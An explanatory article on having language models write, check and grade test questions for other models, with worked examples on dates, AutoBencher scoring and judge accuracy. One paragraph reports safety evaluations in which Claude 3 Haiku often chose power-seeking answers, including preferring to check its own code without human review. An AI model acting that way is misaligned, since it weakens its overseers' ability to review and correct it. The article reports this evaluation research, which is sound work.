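# Using Language Models to Write Test Questions for Other Models and Profile Their Abilities

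## How one model can examine another

A large language model is a program that continues text, which people use for tasks such as answering questions and writing code. To find out what a model can do, someone has to set it tasks and grade the results. They usually use a fixed benchmark, a set of questions and answers that is chosen in advance and given unchanged to every model. Since about 2022, researchers have also used language models to do parts of this work. In the fullest version, one model (the evaluator model) writes the questions and runs the test, and another (the target model) answers. The questions form a generated test, which is one that a model wrote wholly or mainly. The same model can play both roles. For example, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had GPT-4o set tasks for GPT-4o in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*.

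### A small examination about dates

In this invented example, a developer plans to use a model on invoices and wants to know whether it can calculate dates correctly. She tells the evaluator model to write questions that ask for the date a given number of days before or after another date. The questions must cover month ends, year ends and leap years, and each must come with a short program that computes the answer. One of the questions is: "What date falls 45 days after 20 January 2024?"

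The program prints 5 March 2024. This output is the answer key, the recorded correct answer. An answer key can also be a rule or program that decides whether an answer is correct. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method for mathematics questions. The evaluator model writes Python code, and the code's output becomes the key.

The target model receives the question without the program and replies "March 5, 2024". A few lines of code convert the reply to a standard format, compare it with the key and mark it correct. If the developer had wanted a prose explanation of the leap-year rule, this comparison would not have worked, and she would have needed a judge, a model that grades answers. Either the evaluator model or a third model can be the judge.

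Suppose the target gets 19 of the first 20 questions right. It misses the one about 20 January 1900, answering 5 March. The correct answer is 6 March, because 1900 had no 29 February. Years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. One miss could be an accident, so the evaluator model writes eight more questions that cross the end of February in 1800, 1900, 2100 and 2200, and two about 2000, which was a leap year. The target misses seven of the eight, each time by one day, and gets both questions about 2000 right. This step makes the examination an adaptive evaluation, in which the target's earlier answers influence the later questions.

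The evaluator model then adds a line to the capability profile, a structured description of the target's strengths and weaknesses in scores, words, or both: "Counts days correctly across months and ordinary leap years (19 of 19); appears to treat every century year as a leap year (wrong on 8 of 9 questions about century years without a leap day)." This line is more useful to the developer than the total score of 22 out of 30.

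### Four jobs

People say "automated evaluation" of arrangements that have little in common, and it helps to ask which jobs a model actually does in each.

Writing test questions usually includes writing the answer key. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the annotator, who labels the test data before the target sees it, from the evaluator, who assesses the target's output and whom most other papers call a judge. An error in the answer key causes misgrading every time any target answers that question, whereas a grading mistake affects only one answer.

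A model can also rewrite existing questions by translating them or changing their names and numbers. The date question might become one about a library book on a 45-day loan. Rewriting is meant to distinguish a target that can do the task from one that reproduces a published item. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, recall that models such as GPT-3 solved stories from psychology experiments but often failed after trivial changes to them. Rewritten questions still do not cover anything the original set left out.

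Researchers automated grading most readily. Li and colleagues observed in 2024 that many projects used a model to judge responses, but very few used one to write the questions. A benchmark with human-written questions is still fixed, even if a model grades the answers.

The next step is to choose which questions to ask. A statistical rule can do this without a language model by picking items from a bank that people wrote. Open-ended choices, such as whether to add ten more questions about century years, are a job for the evaluator model.

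A system may use a model for one of these jobs or for all of them. *ActuBench* (2026), which produces test questions in actuarial science, uses one agent to check the questions that other agents draft. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, often with tools.) By contrast, the agent in *EvalBuilder* (2026) writes prompts, queries the models available to it, scores their responses by exact matching, program checks or a model judge, and revises the questions and the scoring code together. It aims to produce a small benchmark that ranks models as a large, expensive one would.

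### Why hand the work to a model

One reason to have models write test questions is that hard questions are expensive to get from people. Questions that a strong model still gets wrong often have to come from leading specialists, and each can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, according to Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) in *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*. Once the questions are public, they can also end up in the training data of later models, which is called contamination, and a good score may then reflect recall. Even without contamination, a benchmark reaches saturation when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them, and replacing it costs more money.

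Lu and colleagues add that a fixed test set, whatever its budget, contains only what its makers thought to include. Nobody writing a general arithmetic test would have included ten questions about February in century years. An evaluator model that reads the target's answers can immediately follow up on anything odd for a few cents.

### The early history

Programs wrote exam questions long before large language models existed. *ActuBench* traces automatic question generation back more than two decades. Early programs rearranged the grammatical structure of sentences and ranked the results statistically, while later neural networks learned from pairs of sentences and questions. Much of this work was for education, so the questions were meant for people to answer.

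In 2021 Reynolds and McDonell suggested in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* that language models might judge answers to open-ended benchmark questions. The suggestion takes up one paragraph near the end of a paper about GPT-3 and concerns only grading. They argued that checking a solution is often easier than producing one, and observed, without giving figures, that GPT-3 was far more reliable at spotting a bizarre or faulty passage than at writing passages without faults. The argument applies to problems such as sudoku, where anyone can check a completed grid by working through it, but not to questions of fact, because a judge that lacks a fact can't work out whether an answer stating it is true.

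Question-writing followed in 2022, when Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, describes one of the datasets, which has 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories. People wrote about a third of the questions, and an early internal model of the AI company Anthropic wrote the rest. One call to the model produced a question, a separate call decided which choice displayed the behaviour being tested, and crowd workers spot-checked the result. The questions tested tendencies rather than abilities. A typical item asks the target model whether it would like to check its own code without human review, and no choice is factually correct. The same division of labour also works for tests of ability.

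When the post's writers tested Claude 3 Haiku on power-seeking, it chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. They reduced the average gap between the two kinds of question to two or three percentage points by using a newer model to write the questions, but only after steering it towards the topics the human writers had picked. A good part of the gap therefore seems to have come from the two sets asking about different things under the same heading. It is less clear which set was better. A model judge gave the human-written questions an average quality of 7.2 out of 10 and the model-written ones 8.1, but it used a rubric that the post's writers had drawn up themselves.

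*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner*, published by Bai, Ying and colleagues in June 2023, described a full examination in which one model writes the questions, asks follow-ups and grades the answers. Bai and colleagues had first used GPT-4 only as a grader. It judged answers from LLaMA, an open model from Meta, to questions from an existing benchmark, and 18 of 100 judgments were wrong. They attributed the errors mainly to gaps in GPT-4's own knowledge, which is the weak point in the 2021 argument. They then had the grader write the questions as well, and instructed it to ask only about things it understood thoroughly. GPT-4 wrote ten questions on each of 1,000 topics, and human experts who checked its own answers to 100 of them found no mistakes.

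This remedy tends to produce an easy test, because the examiner stays within what it can answer comfortably. ChatGPT earned full marks on 99.3% of the questions, and Vicuna-13B, a much smaller open model, on 96.5%, so the test was already saturated for these two models when it was published. Side-by-side comparison separated them better, with GPT-4 picking ChatGPT's answer over Vicuna's in 68% of cases. However, Bai and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase Vicuna's answers, kept 100 rewrites that human annotators considered equal in quality to the originals, and found that GPT-4 favoured the rewrites. Some of the 68% may therefore reflect a bias toward ChatGPT's style.

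Follow-up questions exposed gaps in knowledge behind correct answers. Flan-T5, a Google model, correctly named silicon as the main material of semiconductor devices. GPT-4 then asked what advantages silicon has, and Flan-T5 replied that it is a nonrenewable resource and the most abundant element on Earth. GPT-4 asked many such follow-ups, each after an answer that had earned full marks, and Flan-T5 earned full marks on only 15.1% of them.

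Bai and colleagues also tried peer examination, in which Claude, ChatGPT, Bard and Vicuna each wrote 100 questions and graded the other three models' answers. ChatGPT got full marks on 100% of Bard's questions but only 41% of Claude's. Because each examiner both wrote and graded its questions, it is unclear from these figures whether Claude asked harder questions or marked more strictly. This difference between examiners distorts the averages. Claude averaged 98% and the others 77% to 80%, but Claude was the only model that did not answer Claude's questions. After Bai and colleagues rescaled each examiner's marks so that the best candidate received 100, the highest and lowest scores were about two points apart.

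In the same month, Gandhi and colleagues gave the model a much smaller role. They wanted to test theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe and want. They set the logical structure of the stories themselves and had GPT-4 fill in the sentences. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others. The correct answer follows from the structure and doesn't depend on GPT-4's opinion of the story. The researchers assembled 5,000 items from 200 filled templates, and human participants rated a sample of these higher than items from an earlier test written by crowd workers. Two of the researchers checked 100 templates. One judged that about 8% strayed from the assigned structure, and the other about 4%, so even a fixed structure does not guarantee a sound item.

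In 2024 and 2025, researchers moved from having the evaluator model write lists of questions to having it search for them as an agent. Li and colleagues had it propose topics, test a "candidate" model on them, and use the scores to propose harder ones. Lu and colleagues had a "scientist" model keep an archive of tasks and look for interestingly new ones. Brown and colleagues had the evaluator study the target model's mistakes before writing the next question.

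*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models write test questions. A panel of 2025 models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind. Automatic checks rejected between 3.5% and 14.1% of the questions, depending on which model wrote them. A model's skill at writing tests was only loosely related to its skill at answering them (a rank correlation of about 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The strongest available model is therefore a reasonable default choice of evaluator, but it won't necessarily write the best tests.

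### What any such examination has to answer

An answer key can mark a correct answer wrong if the question is ambiguous. In the date example, a program computed the key without error, but the question didn't name the calendar. Russia used the Julian calendar until 1918, and in that calendar February 1900 had 29 days. The target's answer, "5 March 1900", is therefore correct for a Russian document of the period.

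Nine of the developer's 30 questions concerned century years without a leap day, because the evaluator model had found problems there. That choice is sensible for locating a fault, but it makes the result of 22 out of 30 far too pessimistic as an estimate of how often the target will get an invoice date wrong.

A model may gain an advantage on a test it wrote or graded, which is called self-bias. For this reason, Carro and colleagues recommend a judge from outside the target's model family. The peer examination showed that this precaution doesn't remove other preferences. No model there graded itself, but the marks still depended heavily on which model asked the questions.

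Whether a score means what readers take it to mean depends partly on reliability, the degree to which repeating the examination gives the same result. Even a perfectly reliable test lacks construct validity if it measures something other than the ability it is named for. The date questions, for example, might measure how well a model follows an output format. The result also depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools and attempts that an examiner uses to bring out a model's best performance. Bai and colleagues found that the larger LLaMA model earned full marks on 38.5% of the questions without examples and on 62.9% when given five examples first.

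## How an evaluator model comes up with questions

When someone simply asks a language model for hard test questions, it tends to choose famous topics. Li and colleagues noticed this in early trials of *AutoBencher*, and also found that the model might record wrong answers and could not write questions too hard for it to solve. Researchers deal with these problems by giving the model a procedure. It can rewrite published questions, search for topics that score well on stated criteria, or explore freely while a filter removes repeats.

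### Rewriting known questions

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*, used GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023, to rewrite items from existing benchmarks. One instance of the model changes a question, and another checks that the meaning has survived. (Zhu and colleagues call the checker a judge, but it never sees a target's answers.)

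Take the date question from the invoice example as a multiple-choice item: "What date falls 45 days after 20 January 2024?", with 4, 5, 6 and 7 March as the choices. The method makes five changes:

1. Reword the question: "Count 45 days forward from 20 January 2024. Which date do you reach?"
2. Reword the choices, so that "5 March" becomes "the fifth day of March".
3. Shuffle the choices. Ordinary code does this without a model.
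4. Add a detail that is relevant but no help, such as "A supplier issues an invoice on Saturday 20 January 2024 and emails it to the customer."
5. Add a fifth choice that is plausible but wrong, such as 5 April.

The checker compares each rewritten version with the original and answers yes or no. If a rewording turned 45 days into 45 working days, the checker should answer no, and the first instance would have to try again. Only the first and fourth changes work on benchmarks without answer choices.

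Zhu and colleagues tested six models on four benchmarks, and every model lost points on all four. GPT-4-Turbo fell from 84.4% to 68.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 96.2% to 84.7% on a set of school science questions. On school maths problems it fell from 95.2% to 88.5%. It lost less than a point on three reasoning tasks.

They took the drops as a sign of contamination, but the new questions may also be harder. A fifth plausible choice gives any model another wrong answer to pick, whether or not it has seen the original question, and adding one was among the changes that lowered scores the most. Shuffling, which doesn't change the content, lowered scores little and even raised those of two GPT models on the science questions.

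As a control, Zhu and colleagues collected 30 new questions from experts. GPT-4 scored 60% on them both before and after rewriting, so the rewriting had not made these questions harder overall. However, these were reasoning questions, and GPT-4-Turbo's scores on the published reasoning tasks had also barely fallen. The control is therefore weak evidence about the 15-point fall on MMLU, which depends heavily on knowledge. Some rewrites also changed the meaning of the question, although human checkers judged 94% of a sample equivalent to the originals.

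A better test needs the same model with and without contamination. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, made such pairs by contaminating models on purpose. They chose ten fairly small models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, that had passed three contamination checks on five benchmarks. Then they trained each model on a benchmark's own questions. They tried 20 ways of rewriting, including the combination that Zhu and colleagues had used, and measured two things:

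- **Fidelity** is the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and the rewritten version.
- **Resistance** is the share of rewritten questions on which the model gets the same result before and after it has trained on the originals.

Both measures compare results question by question because a model can get the same total with different questions right. Suppose a clean model gets questions 1 to 6 right on a ten-question original and questions 3 to 8 right on the rewritten version. It scores 60% both times, but four results have changed, so fidelity is only 0.6. Leaving every question unchanged gives a perfect fidelity of 1, but resistance may be poor. Replacing a maths benchmark with history questions might give high resistance, but the new test would no longer measure maths.

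None of the 20 methods had significantly better resistance than leaving the questions unchanged across all five benchmarks, and none did well on both measures. So a model that answers an original correctly but fails its paraphrase is worth investigating, but the failure alone doesn't show that it memorised the original. A stable score doesn't rule out training on the originals either, because that training can also raise scores on the rewrites.

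The method also needs a capable evaluator model. When Zhu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo or Gemini Pro as the checker, it accepted questions whose meaning had changed. When those models did the rewriting, they often changed the meaning, and GPT-4-Turbo did not reliably detect this. Today's models probably paraphrase much better than these 2023 models, but better paraphrasing would not by itself remove a contaminated model's advantage.

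### Searching for stated goals

Zhu and colleagues did not let their agents write entirely new problems, because they could not guarantee the answers. *AutoBencher*, published at ICLR 2025, has the evaluator write new problems using reference articles or code libraries that the target cannot see. The evaluator was a January 2024 version of GPT-4, and the targets, which included Claude 2 and 3, Gemini Pro and several Llama models, were of similar age.

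The search is over short descriptions of possible datasets, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution". For each description the evaluator writes a small set of questions, and the models' accuracies on that set form a list, *v*. Li and colleagues score the list on three criteria:

difficulty = 1 − max(*v*)

separability = mean of |*v* − mean(*v*)|

novelty = 1 − rank correlation(*p*, *v*)

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. Separability is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean, and it is low when the accuracies are so close that a little noise could change the models' order. For novelty, a linear regression predicts the models' accuracies on the new dataset, *v*, from their scores on earlier benchmarks. If the predictions, *p*, put the models in the same order as *v*, the new dataset adds no information about their ranking.

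In the invented example below, three models have taken one earlier benchmark and two new sets of questions. Fordism is the system of mass production named after Henry Ford.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier benchmark | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| New set on World War II | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| New set on Fordism | 50% | 60% | 40% |

The World War II set has a difficulty of 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. The three models' accuracies differ from the mean of 0.90 by 0.05, 0 and 0.05, so separability is about 0.033. The earlier benchmark predicts their order exactly, so novelty is 0.

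For Fordism, difficulty is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. The mean is 0.50 and the distances from it are 0, 0.10 and 0.10, so separability is about 0.067. The best-fitting line predicts 55%, 50% and 45%, which puts A ahead of B, but B came first. Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders is 0.5, so novelty is also 0.5.

Li and colleagues multiply separability by 10, because it is usually much smaller than the other two scores, and then add the three. The World War II set gets 0.05 + 0.33 + 0 = 0.38 and the Fordism set gets 0.40 + 0.67 + 0.50 = 1.57, so the search would choose Fordism.

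Novelty can be 0 even when a benchmark exactly reverses the models' usual order. If the models had scored 40%, 50% and 60% on Fordism, for example, a downward-sloping line would predict those scores perfectly. With three models and two earlier benchmarks, the regression could normally fit any result, so the measure only makes sense with many more models than earlier benchmarks.

A run of *AutoBencher* goes as follows:

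1. The evaluator proposes five descriptions in a field such as history.
2. The program drops unimportant topics. In most fields, a topic has to have a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 page views. The researchers judged mathematics topics by hand.
3. The evaluator writes 50 questions for each remaining description, and one target model answers them.
4. The evaluator sees every description so far with the target's accuracy, for example 90% on "Important events in WWII" and 70% on "history of science". It then proposes five more that it expects to be harder.

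After eight rounds there are up to 40 descriptions. The program calculates the combined score only at this point, because novelty and separability require results from all the models. The evaluator then writes a larger set of questions for the description with the highest score. Li and colleagues report that a run costs about $15.

They compared the results with human-written benchmarks, including the relevant parts of MMLU. Each cell below gives the human-written score first and *AutoBencher*'s second.

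| Field | Novelty | Difficulty | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 → 0.39 | 0.10 → 0.44 | 0.031 → 0.042 |
| Economics | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.06 → 0.32 | 0.011 → 0.026 |
| Science | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.40 → 0.48 | 0.020 → 0.031 |
| Multilingual | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 0.043 → 0.047 |
| Mathematics | 0.24 → 0.84 | 0.39 → 0.51 | 0.178 → 0.122 |

Li and colleagues report average gains of 27 percentage points in novelty, 22 in difficulty and one in separability, and say that the questions improved in every field. The averages match the results in history, economics and science, but the multilingual questions were far easier than the human-written ones, and the mathematics questions separated the models less well.

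The comparison also favours the search, because it looks for one narrow topic with low scores and is then measured against broad exams. Choosing only the hardest part of MMLU would also produce a harder test. Still, the feedback in step 4 clearly helps. Without it, difficulty fell from 0.44 to 0.26 in history and from 0.48 to 0.14 in science, and the science figure is well below that of the human-written questions.

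The search found differences between models that a broad exam's average score would hide. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average on the human-written economics tests but sixteenth on Fordism, while OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, ranked eighth on average but second on Fordism. On the Permian extinction, Gemini Pro ranked seven places lower than expected, and Claude 2.0 ranked four places lower.

Flawed questions can also raise the difficulty score. For example, the recorded answer to a question about Fordism's major advantage for industrial production is that it reduced the manpower needed, but a target model could reasonably answer lower prices or faster output. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the questions, which is too few to explain most of the difficulty in history or economics.

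### Exploring without a set topic

*AutoBencher* needs someone to name a field and decide what makes a good test. Lu and colleagues instead ask the evaluator to look for surprising abilities and failures in any field. In their main experiment, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was both evaluator and target.

The program keeps an archive of earlier tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!". In each round, the evaluator sees the code of one earlier task that the target solved, along with summaries of others, and must write a new task.

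The evaluator proposes a task family, a small Python program containing two versions of a task, instructions for the target model and a scoring function. For example, the two versions might require finding the date 45 days after 20 January in 2024 and in 1900. For the 1900 version, the scoring function would return 1 for "6 March 1900" and 0 for "5 March 1900", with no partial credit. When code cannot score the answer, as with a short story, the function calls GPT-4o to judge it. The evaluator also names the ability the family is meant to measure and estimates how difficult a person would find it.

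The evaluator then checks its own draft. The program tries the draft on the target and gives the evaluator the result. The evaluator looks for bugs, unclear instructions, hints that give the answer away and ways to score without doing the task. It can also adjust the difficulty. This check runs for up to five rounds, and a task can be kept even if the target fails it, as long as the task itself is sound.

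The program then checks whether the family is "interestingly new". It finds the five most similar families in the archive using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts have similar numbers. GPT-4o compares the new family with these five and outputs yes or no. Its instructions mention the subject, the ability, the difficulty and whether the target succeeded, so a familiar kind of task can count as new if the target unexpectedly fails it.

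The target attempts each question five times because a model's answers can vary between attempts. It reasons step by step each time, and a success rate of 60% counts as a pass.

GPT-4o accepted 1,330 of 5,000 proposals as new, and a clustering program sorted those into 25 groups. The run cost $450, or about 34 cents for each task that passed the filter. Lu and colleagues report about 10 cents a task, a figure that counts every proposal as a task.

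About 20% of proposals still counted as new at the end. Lu and colleagues conclude that the search had not exhausted GPT-4o's abilities, which is plausible, but the rate depends on how easily the filter counts a variation as new. It also depends on the evaluator. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks for GPT-4o, the same filter accepted 2,873. In three shorter runs of 500 proposals each, GPT-4o covered roughly the same areas every time, so its choice of subjects was at least fairly stable.

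GPT-4o passed about 89% of the tasks it set itself. It passed all 61 tasks about dialogue and social situations and all 41 about legal texts, but only 55% of the 31 on advanced mathematics and 70% of the 104 on puzzles. Tasks about dialogue and legal drafting are often open-ended, so GPT-4o may well have judged many of those answers itself, which makes its perfect scores on them weaker evidence of ability than they seem.

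Some failures were surprisingly basic. When told to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. Another example is less convincing. GPT-4o had to reverse the words of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, which Lu and colleagues list as a failure. But the word was already capitalised by the third step, so a literal search for "dog" would find nothing to replace.

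After this filtering, Lu and colleagues still had to pick out the results worth reading. Crowd workers marked about 37% of the tasks as surprising, which was too many to be useful, and the model's choices didn't match the researchers' views, so they chose their examples by hand.

### Building tasks for scientific agents

Most of the tasks described so far fit in a single prompt. A scientific agent, by contrast, has to open data files, run analyses and decide whether the intermediate results make sense. To test that, the evaluator must create the data as well as the question. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) did this for computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging, using two recent evaluators, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in separate runs.

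The evaluator begins with a concept made up of a scientific area, a type of data and the operations the target should have to perform. It draws on existing benchmark questions and methods from published research. It then writes a recipe that specifies where the data will come from, how to compute the answer and what the question must not reveal. It uses the recipe to produce the question, the files and an answer key that a program can match exactly.

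The same model then tries to solve the task three times without the answer key. A judge, again the same model, reads the attempts and decides whether the question has one clear answer. A clear task counts as easy if all three attempts succeed, moderate if only some do, and hard if none do. The evaluator revises the recipe until the task is both clear and hard. After four unsuccessful revisions in a row, it changes the concept, and it stops after ten rounds in total. It also records what worked and what didn't, and uses these notes to help choose later concepts.

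In one task, the target had to work out how many original molecules were in a sample from the short genetic barcodes attached to them. In the first version, counting the different barcodes gave the right answer. The evaluator then revised the task by altering some barcodes to imitate sequencing errors, so that one molecule could appear under several slightly different barcodes. The target counted the errors as extra molecules on all three attempts.

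The notes also made a large difference. Solvers succeeded 66.7% of the time on materials science tasks that Opus 4.8 wrote without notes and 35.0% of the time on those it wrote with them. The share of hard tasks rose from 15% to 50%.

Each evaluator made 50 tasks per field, which Kim and colleagues gave to ten models. In computational biology, the models averaged 79.8% on the human-written benchmark, 57.4% on the tasks by Opus 4.8 and 74.1% on those by GPT-5.6 Sol. In materials science, the averages were 95.7%, 70.2% and 77.6%. The drops of 22.4 and 25.5 points that Kim and colleagues emphasise are for Opus 4.8's tasks alone. The biology comparison is also a little uneven, because six of the ten human-benchmark scores came from a public leaderboard, with different or unreported reasoning settings.

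Newer models already did well on many of these tasks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, averaged 94.0% across the three fields on the tasks written by GPT-5.6 Sol and 80.8% on those written by Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to keep regenerating the tests with newer evaluators, and the scores do suggest that any one set will soon be too easy.

The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on difficulty. The generated tasks got higher average ratings than the human-written ones in all three fields, but the raters were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that wrote the generated tasks. In materials science, even these raters found the generated answers harder to verify. They rated verifiability at 4.76 out of 5 for the human-written questions, 3.49 for Opus 4.8's tasks and 3.93 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. Verifiability matters because the procedure favours tasks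 that the solver fails, and a solver will also fail when the answer key is wrong.

Tasks of this kind also cost far more than short text questions. Each cost between $22 and $58 with Opus 4.8 and between $110 and $114 with GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly for building the tasks and trying to solve them. Collecting material can be cheaper than inventing it. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) starts from a written specification of a software-engineering benchmark and uses agents to search for suitable cases, turn them into runnable tasks and test those in a fresh environment. Each task took an average of 36 minutes and cost 79 cents. Bouzenia and Pradel caution that a task that runs still needs further checks before it can be considered valid.

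## How the evaluator knows the right answer

In the date example, a short program computed the answer key, so the key didn't depend on the evaluator model's knowledge of the calendar. Many answer keys can't be computed this way. If the evaluator writes the key from memory and is no more able than the target, some of the target's correct answers will be counted as mistakes because the key is wrong. These false mistakes make up a larger share of a better target's total, because it makes fewer real ones.

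Errors in an answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 true-or-false questions and records the wrong answer to 20 of them. Models A and B both get the other 80 right, but A gets 5 of these 20 right and B gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. Because each question has only two possible answers, a model that gets one of the 20 wrong matches the key and earns a point. Under this key, A therefore scores 80 plus 15, or 95, and B scores 80 plus 5, or 85.

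Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens when questions have two possible answers and every tested model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right. Real models miss some of those questions, but the problem remains. Llama 3 70B answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly. When Dorner and colleagues used its answers as the key to that exam, the order of ten leading models changed considerably.

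Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 ask only about things it understood thoroughly, which produced an easy test. The other remedies are meant to give the evaluator an advantage on the particular question, even if the target model is just as capable overall.

### Questions that are easier to check than to answer

Lu and colleagues defend their model judge by arguing, as Reynolds and McDonell did in 2021, that checking an answer is often easier than solving the problem. In one of Lu's tasks, GPT-4o had to place the numbers 1 to 9 in a three-by-three grid so that every row, column and diagonal added up to 15. Checking a completed grid takes only eight additions and none of the searching needed to find one.

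The argument fails for questions of fact, and questions of interpretation can depend on facts too. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) collects 236 questions from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. One question quotes Othello's "Excellent wretch!" speech and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. According to the expert's answer, it doesn't, because Othello has no suspicions at this point in the play and "wretch" is a term of tenderness. A judge without this information might give full marks to a fluent essay about jealousy.

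Judges also make mistakes on answers that are easy to check. GPT-4o solved the equation 2*x*² + 3*x* − 5 = 0 with "1, -2.5". Substitution confirms that both solutions are correct, but the judge failed the answer. It also failed a correct volume for a cone with its top cut off. Lu and colleagues suggest that the software sometimes handled replies badly. The cone task required all the working, but the software graded only the text after the word "Answer:", so the judge may never have received the working.

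An evaluator can also choose the answer first and build the question around it. For example, it could multiply the primes 1,009 and 2,003 and ask which two primes have the product 2,021,027. Multiplying is easier than factoring, and only one pair of primes is correct. Gandhi and colleagues' story templates similarly fixed the correct answer in advance. Li and colleagues suggest extending the idea to web research. A model that browses at random will come across facts that are hard to find on purpose, and it can write questions about them.

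However, a question built backwards may have correct answers that the evaluator never considered. If the evaluator starts from a page about Bach and writes "Which German composer was born in 1685?", it will mark Handel wrong. The method also doesn't work for questions whose answers nobody knows yet, such as whether a proposed experiment will work.

Programs are the most dependable source of answers where they apply, and they supplied the answers in the date example and in *AutoBencher*'s mathematics questions. But correct code doesn't guarantee a suitable question. Under the topic "Probability of two dependent events", Li and colleagues give a sample question about the chance of rolling a 1 on a die and then flipping tails on a coin. The program's answer, 0.08333, is correct, but the two events are independent, so the question doesn't belong under that topic.

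Essays and explanations still need a judge to grade them. According to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), older programs that measure an answer's similarity to a reference text don't work on open-ended questions.

### Information the target doesn't have

For history questions, *AutoBencher* searches Wikipedia for articles on the topic and shows them only to the evaluator, which uses them to write questions and answers. The article must support the answer, but the question has to make sense without it. For questions in other languages, the evaluator first writes the question and answer in English, where models tend to reason better, and a translation system then translates both.

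When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write economics questions without source articles, both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus saturated the test, and the median model scored 95%. When GPT-4 Turbo used the articles to write the questions, the best model scored 68%.

To check the answers, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo select the relevant paragraph of the article and asked crowd workers whether it supported the answer in the key. If the paragraph didn't contain the answer, other workers looked at the whole article. Computer science PhD students checked the mathematics. The error rate was about 3% in mathematics and economics. In history and science it was about 7%, not far above the 1–5% that Li and colleagues cite for human-made datasets.

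These figures probably undercount faulty questions, because an answer can agree with the article even when the question is unclear or has other correct answers. One published question is "What is the 13C / 12C ratio of buried sedimentary organic matter below normal?", and its answer key is "2.0 to 2.5% below normal". Someone with the article open can guess what the question means, but the target doesn't have the article. Other questions, like the earlier one about Fordism's major advantage, have more than one reasonable answer.

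The remedy fails when the outside source is no better than the evaluator. Li and colleagues could not reliably test languages with little available text, because the translation system was itself a language model and translated them poorly. They mention extra computing time as another possible advantage for the evaluator. That may help with a long calculation, but it won't supply a fact the model never learned.

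Even with a key, a judge has to decide whether a reply matches it. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. A judge with a wrong key tends to follow it, so a second model can miss an error in the key. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave models false solutions to physics questions. The models then marked answers less accurately, although they still ranked them in roughly the same order.

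### How people judged the tasks and grades

Lu and colleagues ran a survey to check both the tasks that GPT-4o set itself and the automatic grading of its answers. The participants, who all had experience using language models, considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, meaning that the instructions made sense and fitted the task's description and the ability it was supposed to measure. Participants also judged whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, and their verdicts matched the automatic grades with an F1 score of 0.86.

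F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the grader's passes that people also consider correct, and recall is the share of the answers people consider correct that the grader passes. In this invented example, people and an automatic grader have each judged the same 100 answers:

| | People: correct | People: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: pass | 71 | 14 |
| Grader: fail | 9 | 6 |

Precision is 71/85, or about 0.84, and recall is 71/80, or about 0.89. F1 is their harmonic mean:

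F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.86

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The score of 0.86 is less impressive than it looks, because this grader passed 14 of the 20 wrong answers. A grader that passed every answer would have a higher F1 of 0.89 (precision 0.80, recall 1).

GPT-4o's automatic pass rate was also high, at about 89%. If people also judged most of the answers correct, the F1 of 0.86 is weak evidence that automatic grading detects failures. In an appendix, Lu and colleagues call their F1 scores "class-balanced" without explaining the term. If they weighted passes and failures equally, the score is considerably stronger evidence.

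The automatic grades were slightly lenient overall, with more false passes than false failures. They agreed reasonably well with participants' judgments on tasks that participants rated up to "Difficult", but less well on those rated "Very Difficult". As tasks got harder, the automatic pass rate hardly changed, while the share of answers that participants considered correct dropped steeply. So either the automatic grader passed many bad answers to the hardest tasks, or the participants rejected good ones.

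We can't tell which from the survey. Participants had at most two minutes per task and earned 25 cents for each. Their average pay of $15.79 an hour implies they spent about a minute on each task, which is enough time to judge whether a short story has an ending but not to check a long proof.

### A pyramid with a missing box

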